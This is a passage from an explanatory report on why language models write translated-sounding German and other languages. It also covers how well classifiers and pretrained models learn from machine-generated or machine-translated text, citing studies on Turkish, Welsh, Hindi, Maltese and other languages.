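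In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, including German, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They trained another model on the other four languages without English. In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers represented the languages in a largely shared way. A shared internal space can therefore form without English, though a model trained mostly on English may still place that space closer to English.

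*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) is the most direct test. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt for the good translation into the prompt for the bad one, one layer at a time. When the prompt for the good translation asked for English, copying the state from around layer 16 usually switched the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The sentence's content carried over only from layer 17 onward. Other target languages became fixed around layer 24.

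Two other models showed the same order, so the English signal is more than a side effect of the logit lens. But it can't be an English draft of the sentence in question, because it works equally well with an unrelated sentence. It looks more like a default that later layers override.

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarizes a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found shared and language-specific parts of the model working together, with English often dominating when languages competed. None of these experiments measured whether models that rely more on English internally write less natural German.

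### Translated text on the web

A model can also learn translationese by imitation. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues took sentence pairs that a program had matched across languages in Common Crawl and merged the pairs that shared a sentence. For example, an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair whose English sentence was "hello" became one group of three. The resulting groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

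Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups with at least three languages. The collection contains only sentences with at least one counterpart in another language, and it includes the originals, so this figure is not the share of the web that machines have translated. In the underlying crawl, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a counterpart.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. An automatic quality score for translations from English to German fell from 76.5 in groups of two languages to 69.7 in groups of eight or more, and scores for seven other translation directions also fell as groups grew. The builders of another web collection told Thompson and colleagues that filtering out the output of common translation plug-ins removes most of their matched text in low-resource languages.

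The topics also differed. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share labelled "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% in groups of two to 40.1% in the largest groups. When the researchers looked up 100 of these, most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners. The articles showed no signs of translation into English, so they were probably written in English and machine-translated into many languages to earn advertising money.

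This practice affects small languages most. If someone translated a million English pages into every language that a translation program supports, the translations would make up 2% of all pages in a language with 49 million native pages, but 80% in a language with 250,000. Sentences in the ten smallest languages studied belonged to groups of translations that spanned 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Languages that translation programs don't support would not be affected.

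#### Can translated pages explain the German results?

If a model reproduces the average of its training text, the frequency of a word such as *auch* would be

$$f = (1 - s) f_{\text{native}} + s f_{\text{translated}}$$

where $s$ is the share of translated text. Suppose that native writers use *auch* 10 times per 1,000 words and translators 6 times. With $s$ at 20%, the model would use it 9.2 times, still close to native usage. To come closer to the translators, it would need more than half of its German text to be translated. Valentini and colleagues found that the models' use of *auch* was closer to that in translations, so if German has a share anything like the French 17.5%, averaging over web pages is unlikely to be the whole cause.

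A model also adapts to the kind of text requested, rather than only averaging. In the test, the models had to write statements in the European Parliament, whose German record consists mostly of translations from other languages. They may have imitated that record. But this explanation should also apply to Greek, where the classifier found less translationese.

Thompson and colleagues used web crawls from 2017 to 2020, before language models became a common source of web text. They also studied raw pages, while developers filter pages before training on them. The share of translated German in a leading model's training data is unknown.

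### Examples used after pretraining

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, causes translationese. The study covers translation from English to Chinese and from German to English, but not free writing in German.

The researchers collected 200 English and 100 German documents, such as news articles and forum posts, and had five models, including GPT-4, translate them. They also ran the two GPT models with two other prompts. Three expert translators marked every passage whose sentence structure or phrasing was too literal. In one example, *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* became "gain more quality of life" instead of "improve the quality of life".

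Li and colleagues counted a document as affected if the marked passages made up more than 20% of its length. By this standard, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were affected. The English result shows that translationese also occurs when a model writes in its strongest language.

Asking for natural phrasing didn't reliably help. In one comparison, it raised the share of affected GPT-4 documents from 50% to 53%. In another, having GPT-4 polish its own translations lowered the share from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

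The same experts then checked a sample of examples used to train translation models. In 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones, more than 20% of the text was too literal.

#### Polishing or removing the examples

To test whether such examples cause the problem, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three versions of the same collection of about 31,600 sentence pairs. The experts ranked the resulting Llama translations for naturalness, with 1 as the best rank:

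| Translations used for training | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A model trained on the original examples translated *warten mit einer Authentizität auf* as "wait with an authenticity", confusing the verb *aufwarten* ("offer") with *warten* ("wait"). After training on polished examples, it produced "deliver a level of authenticity". New translations by GPT-4 helped much less than polishing, so the improvement didn't come just from copying a stronger model.

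The researchers also ranked the examples by perplexity and discarded the least predictable. Discarding up to 40% made the translations more natural, and discarding 20% also improved their overall quality. Larger cuts made both worse.

In another test, on English-to-German translation, polishing the training examples lowered perplexity from 56.5 to 44.0. (The paper's text gives 40.0, but only 44.0 fits its reported average.) No one ranked these German translations, and perplexity alone is weak evidence.

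#### From translation to free writing

These experiments show that supervised examples can make translations more or less literal. It is plausible that such examples also cause translationese when there is no source text, because developers often translate English instructions and answers to get training material in other languages, but the experiments don't show this. The effect could also help explain why GPT-5's Polish sounded translated. Li and colleagues leave open how much pretraining and reinforcement learning contribute.

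Swedish provides some evidence that a model's text can sound translated from English even without an English source text. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 English subtitle sentences, each with a translated-sounding Swedish version and a more idiomatic one by a native speaker. For example, the translated-sounding version of "You're a detective" is \**Du är en detektiv*, although Swedish leaves out the article before an occupation. The paper then tests which of the two versions smaller models assign a higher probability to.

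The models often gave the translated-sounding version the higher probability, even without the English sentence in the prompt, and did so more often when it was included. The human versions contain about 3% more words, which would put them at a slight disadvantage if the test compared total probabilities. Kunz and colleagues show that the tendency exists outside translation prompts, but they do not show whether the models acquired it during pretraining or later.

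### German compared with Greek and Pashto

The classifiers found less translationese in Greek and, less certainly, in Pashto than in German. Each suggested cause leads to a different expectation:

| Suggested cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| English-like internal states | More translationese in Greek and Pashto if models rely on English where they have little text, but more in German if similarity to English matters more |
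| Translated web pages | More in the language with the larger translated share, probably one with less text |
| Literal examples after pretraining | More in the language with more translated examples, possibly German |

The comparison hardly tests whether models work internally in English, because either result would be consistent with that hypothesis. The figures from Schut and colleagues give little support to the idea that a language's similarity to English matters. In Llama 3.1 70B, an English equivalent appeared for 58% of German words and 55% of Mandarin ones, and spellings shared by German and English could account for the difference.

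Translated web pages are the explanation that fits the result worst. Even if models have seen less translated text in Greek and Pashto, it could still be a larger share of all the text they have seen in those languages, and the web study suggests that this share tends to be higher in small languages. Careful filtering, or translation data that developers add on purpose, could reverse this pattern.

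Fine-tuning fits the evidence better, at least for Llama. Llama 3.1 officially supports German and Spanish but not Greek or Pashto, so its successor Llama 3.3, which Valentini and colleagues tested, probably had more fine-tuning in German and Spanish. It is not known whether those fine-tuning examples were translated.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Valentini and colleagues propose testing models with documented pretraining data. The clearest version of this test would be to train several models of the same size on equal amounts of German and English, varying only how much of the German is translated. One copy of each model would then be fine-tuned on native German answers and another on translated answers. A further set of models would be trained on different amounts of English but only native German.

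Native speakers and a classifier could then judge long German passages from every model, before and after fine-tuning:

- If translationese increases with the translated share of the pretraining text, imitation is a cause.
- If it increases only after fine-tuning on translated answers, those examples are the cause.
- If it remains in models that saw only native German, and increases with the amount of English, influence from English inside the model is the likely cause.

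The causes may also reinforce each other. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared a model trained further on paired translations with one trained on ordinary multilingual text. In a Chinese test, the logit lens showed more English in the late layers of the model trained on translations. Translated training text could therefore be partly responsible for English-like internal states, so an experiment should record both these states and the naturalness of the output.

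An easier test could compare existing models that developers have published both before and after fine-tuning. Bayazit and colleagues found that the internal share of English hardly differed between the two versions. If the fine-tuned versions still wrote German with much more translationese, a change in internal English would be an unlikely cause, and the fine-tuning examples would be the first thing to check.

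## How well do models learn a task from generated examples?

A classifier can learn to sort messages by topic from generated German, even if the German reads like a translation. In a comparison of 11 languages, classifiers trained on generated German scored 3.1 points lower than classifiers trained on human examples. The gap was 5.8 points in English and about 12 in Welsh and Swahili. Results also depend on the task. In another study, models trained on generated examples of idioms did much worse than models trained on human ones in all four languages tested, including English.

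### The usual procedure

A developer who wants to sort messages automatically needs labelled examples, and a large model can write them. The developer names a label, such as "asks about the weather", and requests a hundred messages that fit it, so each message already has its label. A smaller model, which is much cheaper to run, then trains on these messages. To measure how useful the generated messages are for training, researchers train another copy of the small model on the same number of gold examples and test both copies on human text.

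Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) did this with three tasks in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*. Their small model was XLM-R, an older multilingual model with about 270 million parameters. It had to recognize which of ten requests a user was making to a voice assistant, which of seven topics a sentence was about, or whether a text was positive or negative. Four open models wrote 100 examples per label: Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The researchers trained XLM-R ten times on each set of examples and averaged the scores.

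The scores are F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of the texts given a label that deserve it, and recall $R$ is the share of the texts deserving the label that receive it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a test contains 80 requests about alarms. The classifier labels 50 messages as alarm requests, and 40 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 score is 0.62, or 62 on a 100-point scale. Anikina and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of all the labels in a task.

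Their prompts combined up to three ingredients:

- a description of the label, which Llama 3 70B wrote after reading ten English examples
- ten human examples of the label, either in English or in the target language
- "revision", in which the model checked its own examples and rejected those that didn't fit

### Gaps between generated and human examples

The table shows how far scores with generated examples were above or below those with gold data. Each row uses the combination of ingredients that worked best on average in that language. The figures are derived from the paper's full results.

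| Language | Voice requests | Topics | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −2.0 | −9.3 | +2.0 | −3.1 |
| English | −3.0 | −10.6 | −3.8 | −5.8 |
| Azerbaijani | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.7 | −6.0 |
| Welsh | −19.4 | −10.8 | −4.4 | −11.5 |
| Swahili | −10.6 | −13.3 | −14.7 | −12.9 |

German did no worse than English. Its average is raised by sentiment, where generated examples beat human ones, but the human baseline there was weak. The German sentiment texts are mostly about transport and infrastructure, and a classifier trained on 100 human examples per label scored only 65.8. Without sentiment, German still does slightly better, with a gap between human and generated examples of 5.6 points, compared with 6.8 in English.

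Generated examples can differ from the test in length, subject or phrasing, and such differences are a more likely cause of the English gap than bad English. The human examples have an advantage because they come from the same collections as the test, while the generating model was given at most ten of them per label. The English gap is therefore a rough estimate of how much performance drops with generated examples when the language is no obstacle. The Welsh gap is about 6 points larger, and that difference is more likely to reflect the quality of the Welsh.

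Azerbaijani is the closest relative of Turkish in the study, and both languages are agglutinative. Its average gap is almost the same as in English, although the gap is larger for voice requests and smaller for topics. This is encouraging for Turkish, because the researchers count Azerbaijani as low-resource and Turkish has more text. But the evidence is indirect, since nobody ran these three tests in Turkish.

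The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicted the size of the gap. Anikina and colleagues class Swahili as mid-resource and Welsh as low-resource, but the gap was larger for Swahili. Indonesian, also mid-resource, had a gap of 4.8 points, which was smaller than the gap for English.

In Azerbaijani and Welsh, scores levelled off after 50 to 60 generated examples per label, while adding more human examples generally kept raising them.

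### Why a classifier can tolerate unnatural text

A classifier only has to tell labels apart. A fault that is equally common under every label doesn't help it do so, but doesn't mislead it either. Suppose, as a simplification, that words occur independently of one another. The evidence that a text $x$ with words $w_1$ to $w_n$ has label $A$ rather than label $B$ is then

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(w_i \mid A)}{p(w_i \mid B)}$$

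If a language model uses *auch* ("also") half as often as native speakers do, but equally rarely under both labels, the ratio of the word's frequencies under the two labels is 1. The logarithm of that ratio is 0, so *auch* has no effect on a classifier that adds up these logarithms. *Wecker* ("alarm clock") may be fifty times as common in requests about alarms as in requests for recipes, so it has a large effect. XLM-R doesn't add up scores for separate words, but it can also ignore faults unrelated to the label.

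Grammatical mistakes can be just as harmless. The Turkish for "show my alarms" is *alarmlarımı göster*. A model that writes \**alarmlerimi göster* breaks vowel harmony but keeps the words for "alarm" and "show".

In *LexC-Gen*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2024) tested a much cruder kind of text. They had a language model write English examples using words from a bilingual dictionary. A program then replaced the English words with their dictionary translations and kept the English word order, leaving about a third of the words in English because they had no entry. One text in Acehnese, an Indonesian language, was labelled negative and translates word for word as "Hike trails, wonderful plural pursuit but not for me."

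In seven Indonesian languages, classifiers trained on texts translated word for word identified sentiment with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for classifiers trained on human translations. For topic classification in ten other languages, the averages were 59.5% and 61.6%, but the gap varied widely between languages. In Fijian, classifiers trained on the word-for-word texts did better than those trained on human translations (70.2% against 61.7%), while in Tsonga they did much worse (42.2% against 55.9%).

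The method needed far more examples to reach this result, about 37,000 texts for sentiment compared with 500 human translations. Larger sets did better partly because they contained more of the dictionary's words. This may be why adding examples kept improving results long after the point where generated examples in Azerbaijani and Welsh stopped helping. In those languages, the model may have stopped producing anything new.

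Yong and colleagues didn't test tasks that depend on grammar or word order, such as finding names in a text. Faults in the generated examples are likely to do more harm when a model is learning to write than in the tasks they did test, because the model learns to reproduce them.

### Idioms in Turkish and three other languages

In some tasks, the same words appear under both labels. The Turkish phrase *havlu atmak* literally means "to throw a towel", but it can also mean "to give up". In *Plajda bana bir havlu attı*, someone threw me a towel on the beach, while in *Üçüncü sorudan sonra havlu attı*, someone gave up after the third question. Since "towel" and "throw" appear in both sentences, a classifier has to learn which contexts go with each meaning.

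*Using LLMs to Advance Idiom Corpus Construction* (Arslan, Çakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this task in English, Italian, Turkish and Japanese. GPT-4 wrote 200 sentences for each expression, half figurative and half literal. Its 7,200 sentences for the 36 Turkish expressions cost roughly $29, or about 0.4 cents each. The human Turkish sentences came from a crowdsourcing game for native speakers.

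The researchers trained several small models on each kind of sentence and tested them on human sentences. The table shows F1 scores for models built for one language, such as BERTurk for Turkish:

| Language | Trained on GPT-4's sentences | Trained on human sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.1 | 88.7 | −11.6 |
| Italian | 76.6 | 89.2 | −12.7 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 94.4 | −13.6 |
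| Turkish | 78.2 | 88.8 | −10.7 |

Every small model did worse when trained on generated sentences than on human ones, in every language. Averaged over four types of model, the gap was 10 points in English, 11 in Turkish, 13 in Italian and 19 in Japanese. The Japanese gap is partly due to a much larger human training set. A lack of examples can't explain the Turkish gap, because the models had more generated sentences (about 5,800) than human ones (about 4,200).

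Turkish grammar is also an unlikely cause, because the gap in English was almost as large. Arslan and colleagues suggest that people tend to use an idiom in a few typical sentence structures. When they asked GPT-4 for more varied structures, its sentences became more varied than human-written ones in every language except English, but weren't better training material overall. As with topics, the human training sentences came from the same source as the test sentences.

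The generated sentences were still useful. GPT-4 scored 66.4 when asked, without examples, whether a Turkish expression was figurative, while BERTurk, trained on GPT-4's sentences, scored 78.2. But GPT-4 outscored BERTurk when its prompt included a few examples, reaching 82.7 with its own sentences and 86.6 with human ones. A developer who can afford to run the large model may not need to train a small one. The version of GPT-4 dates from early 2024, and a newer model might write better examples.

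### What a filter leaves behind

Developers often have a program or a language model remove bad examples. How much this helps depends on how many were bad to begin with.

For *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3 write factual claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi based on English tables of OECD statistics. One native speaker per language rated a sample. They judged 87% of the 143 English claims, 91% of the Chinese claims and 88% of the Spanish claims to be good, but only 66% of the 49 Hindi claims.

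Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the good claims and removes 70% of the bad ones. These two rates are assumptions, not measurements. For every 100 claims:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good claims before filtering | 87 | 66 |
| Bad claims before filtering | 13 | 34 |
| Good claims kept | 78.3 | 59.4 |
| Bad claims kept | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Share of the filtered set that is bad | 5% | 15% |

The filtered Hindi set contains a slightly larger share of bad claims than the unfiltered English one. The filter keeps 30% of the bad claims and 90% of the good ones, so it divides the ratio of bad to good by three in any language, and a language that starts with a higher ratio still has a higher ratio after filtering. A second filter with the same rates would reduce the bad share of the Hindi claims to about 5%, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. Running the same filter again would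 mostly let through the same bad claims.

The Hindi figure is uncertain. Devasier and colleagues later decided to accept some of the rejected claims, which had only a minor problem with the phrase "among OECD countries". They report that these made up 13% of the Hindi samples. If that means 13% of all 49 claims, 79% were good rather than 66%, and about 8% of the filtered set would be bad. The original 66% also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way because the sample is so small.

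On the other hand, a real filter may work less well than the assumed one. Two language models had already accepted every claim in the sample as supported by the data. They were checking facts rather than the quality of the Hindi, which may be why they let so many of these claims through.

A filter is also likely to work less well in a smaller language. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and native speakers rated the fluency of texts on a five-point scale. For Hitu, a language of Indonesia with very little text online, Gemini's average rating was 1.19 points higher than the native speakers'. For Indonesian, the two averages were almost the same. A filter based on Gemini's ratings would accept many bad Hitu texts.

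The results of Anikina and colleagues include an even clearer failure, on Welsh sentiment classification. With all three ingredients in use, Llama 3 70B accepted every example it generated, but a classifier trained on them scored 34.6, barely more than the 33.3 it would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. Gemma 3 27B rejected 55.5% of its own Welsh examples, and the classifier trained on the rest did no better. A model's rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the examples it keeps.

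### Examples in the target language and revision

Even so, revision usually helped. The table gives the average scores over all 11 languages and four models, for each combination that Anikina and colleagues tried:

| Prompt | Voice requests | Topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 82.5 | 69.6 | 64.4 |
| English examples and description | 83.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| English examples and revision | 84.8 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
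| Target-language examples | 85.3 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Target-language examples and description | 87.2 | 72.1 | 68.8 |
| Target-language examples and revision | 86.7 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Target-language examples, description and revision | 87.7 | 73.0 | 68.6 |
| *Gold data instead of generated text* | *92.8* | *84.0* | *78.3* |

Adding revision to target-language examples raised the scores by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Anikina and colleagues report that revision consistently improved the results, but it lowered the average for sentiment from 68.8 to 68.6 when the prompt also described the label.

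Replacing English examples with ones in the target language, while keeping revision, added 2.0 points for voice requests and 5.7 for sentiment. It made little difference for topics, possibly because people had translated those sentences from English. The gain was largest where models are weak; Swahili examples raised the score for Swahili voice requests from 71.9 to 79.1. German was the only language in which English examples did slightly better, with an average gap of 3.1 points compared with 3.7 for German examples.

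Describing the label in the prompt helped with voice requests but could lower scores on other tasks. In English, the sentiment score with examples and revision fell from 77.2 to 65.6 when the researchers added a description. That drop is larger than the average gap between English and Swahili, so a badly chosen prompt can matter more than the language. This sensitivity also makes the scores for each language's best prompt slightly too high, because the researchers needed human test data to find that prompt.

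Larger models wrote slightly better examples. With the best prompt, the average gap was 6.8 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.6 points for the 70B version. Switching from a description-only prompt to the best combination improved scores by 4 to 7 points, so a small model with good examples can be a sensible choice.

### Giving the model words from a dictionary

Many languages with hardly any text online have a dictionary. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, from October 2026, describes how to generate text from one without training a model. The prompt contains three human examples and 300 dictionary words. About 30 are very common, and the rest are less common words related to a topic such as food or travel. The model writes a sentence or paragraph using whichever words fit.

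The researchers tried this with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini in six Southeast Asian languages. The fluency scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are averages over short sentences, longer sentences and paragraphs. The last two columns show the share of words missing from the dictionary, a rough sign of language confusion.

| Language | Fluency with examples only | Fluency with dictionary words | Missing words with examples only | Missing words with dictionary words |
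|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.90 | 2% | 1% |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.03 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Javanese | 4.21 | 3.76 | 20% | 9% |
| Minangkabau | 3.75 | 4.09 | 22% | 6% |
| Acehnese | 3.21 | 3.89 | 32% | 6% |
| Hitu | 2.24 | 3.03 | 61% | 6% |

The dictionary improved fluency in the three languages that the models wrote worst but lowered it in the other three. The drop in missing words is less impressive than it looks, because the method supplies words from the same dictionary that the check uses. Native speakers gave the fluency scores, so those scores don't have this problem.

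Some of the losses seem to occur because the dictionaries don't match the language the readers use. Native speakers said the Vietnamese dictionary contained uncommon words and lacked everyday alternatives. The Javanese dictionary mainly covers the Yogyakarta variety, while the rater who commented speaks a different dialect. When a model already writes a language well, such a dictionary can lead it to replace words it would have chosen correctly.

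The method also produced more varied text. With examples alone, the share of Minangkabau word sequences that were distinct and fully in the dictionary fell from 36% after 100 sentences to about 15% after 1,000. The share stayed higher with dictionary words. More variety could help if generated examples stop helping because they are repetitive, but the researchers haven't trained a model on these texts, so its effect on task performance is unknown.

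It is also unclear whether the method would help with languages like Turkish. A dictionary lists *ev* ("house") but not *evlerimizden* ("from our houses"), so the model would still have to add the suffixes. The researchers don't claim that their results extend to agglutinative languages. Training a model to prefer natural text, as Guo and colleagues did for Chinese, needs much more native text than a dictionary and a few examples provide.

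### Trained filters

A developer can train a separate classifier to filter the generated texts instead of asking a language model to check its own work. In the word-for-word experiments, the language model often wrote a text that didn't match the requested label, such as a positive review labelled negative. Yong and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 human-labelled English examples and discarded every generated text on which it disagreed with the label. This removed almost two thirds of the 100,000 texts and raised accuracy on sentiment from 56.2% to 70.0%.

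Filtering was easier because it was done while the texts were still in English. The filter checked only the labels, not the quality of the language. This fits the idea that classifiers can tolerate clumsy text much better than wrong labels.

DeRenzi and colleagues trained a classifier to filter generated sentences for language quality in African languages with very little text. They call the results "unremarkable". When hardly any of a model's sentences are good, as with Kanuri, a filter has little to keep. The classifier also needs reliable ratings to learn from, and the Kanuri raters couldn't agree on whether fluent Hausa should count.

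### Adding generated examples to human ones

Most of these experiments replace human examples entirely, but developers who have some human examples can combine them with generated ones. DeRenzi and colleagues tested this combination for speech recognition. They had language models write sentences and a speech synthesizer read them aloud, then trained a recognition model on the recordings. They estimate that producing the synthetic recordings cost less than 1% as much as recording people.

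For Hausa, they compared different mixtures on three sets of human recordings. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so lower is better:

| Training data | FLEURS | NaijaVoices | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours of human speech | 27.8 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| 250 hours human, 250 hours synthetic | 26.2 | 22.9 | 18.7 |
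| 500 hours of human speech | 26.9 | 22.5 | 17.9 |

The mixture did about as well as 500 hours of human speech, but 250 hours of human speech alone did almost as well, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. The experiment shows that synthetic speech did no harm in this mixture, but it can't show that an hour of synthetic speech is as useful as an hour of human speech.

Synthetic speech had more room to help in languages with fewer recordings, but the results were mixed. In Chichewa, adding 68 hours of synthetic speech to 34 hours of human speech lowered the error rate from 35.4% to 33.4% on one test and from 19.8% to 18.5% on another. Adding 136 hours instead made the error rate on the second test higher than with no synthetic speech. In Dholuo, 19 hours of synthetic speech helped on one test but not on the other. Faults in the artificial voices may have contributed to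 these mixed results, so they are only weak evidence about the quality of the generated text.

### Choosing a generator without human test data

Models differ a lot in how useful their examples are, and the best one for German may not be the best for Azerbaijani. Developers normally compare the models on human test data, which many languages lack. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing the models on each other's examples instead.

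Each of $k$ candidate models generates a set of labelled examples. The developer trains a small classifier on the examples $D_i$ from one candidate and tests it on the examples from all the others:

$$\text{RoSE}(i) = \frac{1}{k - 1} \sum_{j \neq i} F_1(D_i \rightarrow D_j)$$

Here $F_1(D_i \rightarrow D_j)$ is the score of a classifier trained on $D_i$ and tested on $D_j$. With three candidates, a classifier trained on examples from model A might score 84 on those from model B and 78 on those from model C, giving A an average of 81. The developer picks the candidate with the highest average.

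Cegin and colleagues tested this with six open models on the same 11 languages and three tasks, which makes 33 cases. They used human test data only to see whether the choice had been right:

| Way of choosing the model | Best model chosen | Average loss compared with the best model |
|---|---|---|
| RoSE | 20 of 33 cases | 0.8 points |
| Largest model | 12 of 33 | 2.5 points |
| Random choice | 5 of 33 | 4.6 points |
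| Most varied vocabulary | 3 of 33 | 5.8 points |

RoSE chose the best model for all three German tasks, where always choosing the largest model would have scored 4.3 points lower on average. In Azerbaijani, RoSE's choices scored 1.8 points below the best model, only slightly better than the 2.0-point loss from always choosing the largest. Choosing the model with the most varied vocabulary was worse than choosing at random, so variety alone is a poor guide to whether examples are useful.

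Like language-model judges, RoSE can miss a flaw that all the candidates share. If they all write the same kind of unnatural German, their examples will suit each other well, and none will lose points for it. RoSE can therefore rank the candidates, but a high score doesn't show that a candidate is good enough. RoSE has only been tried on tasks in which unnatural text does little harm, and idioms might be a harder test.

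RoSE doesn't remove the need for human examples either. The candidate models' prompts contained ten for each label, or 100 in total for the voice requests. Without them, the classifiers scored 8.45 points lower on human text, and three simpler ways of choosing a model did better than RoSE.

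## What happens when translated or generated text is used for pretraining?

Models pretrained on text translated from English can do better on standard multiple-choice tests than models pretrained on ordinary web text in the same language, possibly because the English originals are of higher quality. In Norwegian, the models pretrained on translations did worse on idioms and local knowledge. Unnatural wording matters more in pretraining than in training a classifier, because a language model learns to predict that wording along with the rest of the text.

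### The same web pages in 36 languages

The largest of these experiments, *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), started with 155 million English web pages that an automatic classifier had rated highly, about 100 billion tokens. Small translation programs, mostly from the OPUS-MT family, translated the pages into 36 languages. Tower+, a much larger language model specialized in translation, also translated them into 16 of these languages, including German. Turkish has only the OPUS-MT version.

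The table compares the translations by these small programs (OPUS-MT for German and Turkish, the similar HPLT-MT for Icelandic and Maltese) with HPLT 3.0, an open collection of web text:

| Language | Translated tokens | Web tokens in HPLT 3.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 112 billion | 609 billion | 0.18 |
| Turkish | 116 billion | 150 billion | 0.77 |
| Icelandic | 152 billion | 6.1 billion | 25 |
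| Maltese | 178 billion | 1.0 billion | 182 |

Adding translations gives a German developer relatively little extra text, but it provides almost all of the text available to a Maltese developer. It would nearly double the Turkish collection, and translations would make up more than two fifths of the result.

OPUS-MT translates one sentence at a time, which can cause mistakes that a reader of the whole page would avoid. In "The lamp is new. It is bright", the German for "it" should be *sie*, because *Lampe* is feminine. A program given only the second sentence cannot determine the noun's gender and will probably output *es*.

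To compare translation systems, Idahl and colleagues had one native speaker in each of seven languages rate ten documents without knowing which system had translated them. Tower+ was rated highest in every language. All the systems scored lowest in Czech and Finnish, which have the richest word formation of the seven. Turkish wasn't included, but its word formation resembles that of Finnish, so its OPUS-MT translations may also be among the weaker ones.

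#### Higher scores with less text

Idahl and colleagues then trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their training text, which was either translated or taken from HPLT 2.0, an earlier release of the web collection. The main comparison averages scores on a broad set of tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish.

The models trained on OPUS-MT translations needed about 28 billion tokens to match the score that the models trained on web text reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher than the web models. This difference is relative, so if the web models had scored 40, the others would have scored 46.

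The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could have affected the result. Chance can matter a lot in small models. In *ufakzeka-1*, three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 75, 80 and 81 for helpfulness, which spans almost the full range of scores from the developer's last fourteen versions. But chance is unlikely to explain an advantage this large when it is averaged across five languages.

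Leaked test questions are also an unlikely cause. Idahl and colleagues found about 35,000 English source pages that overlapped with test material. A smaller model trained on the English pages did equally well with and without the overlapping pages.

#### Better translation or better pages?

The translated pages were selected for quality from a huge English crawl, while the web text in the other languages was selected differently and probably less strictly. The experiment therefore varied both translation and selection. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the better English pages may explain the entire gain, "with translation contributing nothing of its own".

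To separate the two causes, researchers would need native text filtered as strictly. Enough German text might remain after filtering for a fair comparison, but the whole Maltese web collection has only a billion tokens, and keeping the best tenth would leave 100 million. A developer working in a small language has to choose between translations of good English pages and a tiny amount of good native text, so the gain can be useful even if translation itself contributes nothing.

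The tests also suit the translated text, because many of them are translations of English tests and their subjects are closer to those of the English pages. Idahl and colleagues used a program that represents texts as lists of numbers to find the 20 documents most similar to each test question across both collections. For ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, 82% of these documents were translated. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, 53% were. The researchers don't treat this as proof that similarity caused the gain.

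### What multiple-choice tests miss

For Swedish, the researchers trained separate models on three translations, one from OPUS-MT and two from different sizes of Tower+. The models scored almost identically on multiple-choice tests, although human raters had clearly preferred the Tower+ translations. Multiple-choice tests only require a model to recognize the right answer, so they can't show whether it writes well.

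To test the models' writing, Idahl and colleagues gave them 100 unfinished sentences in each of German, Spanish, Finnish, Italian and Swedish. One German sentence begins *Das Grundgesetz der Bundesrepublik Deutschland garantiert* ("The Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany guarantees"). An LLM judge, DeepSeek V3.1, compared each continuation with one from a model trained on web text in that language. The models trained on Tower+ translations won these comparisons more often than those trained on OPUS-MT translations, so differences in translation quality carried over into the models' own writing.

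Averaged over the five languages, the judge rated all the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on web text. But in a blind comparison with 482 judgements, people more often preferred the web-trained models for Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. Norwegian Bokmål, one of Norway's two written standards, was the only exception.

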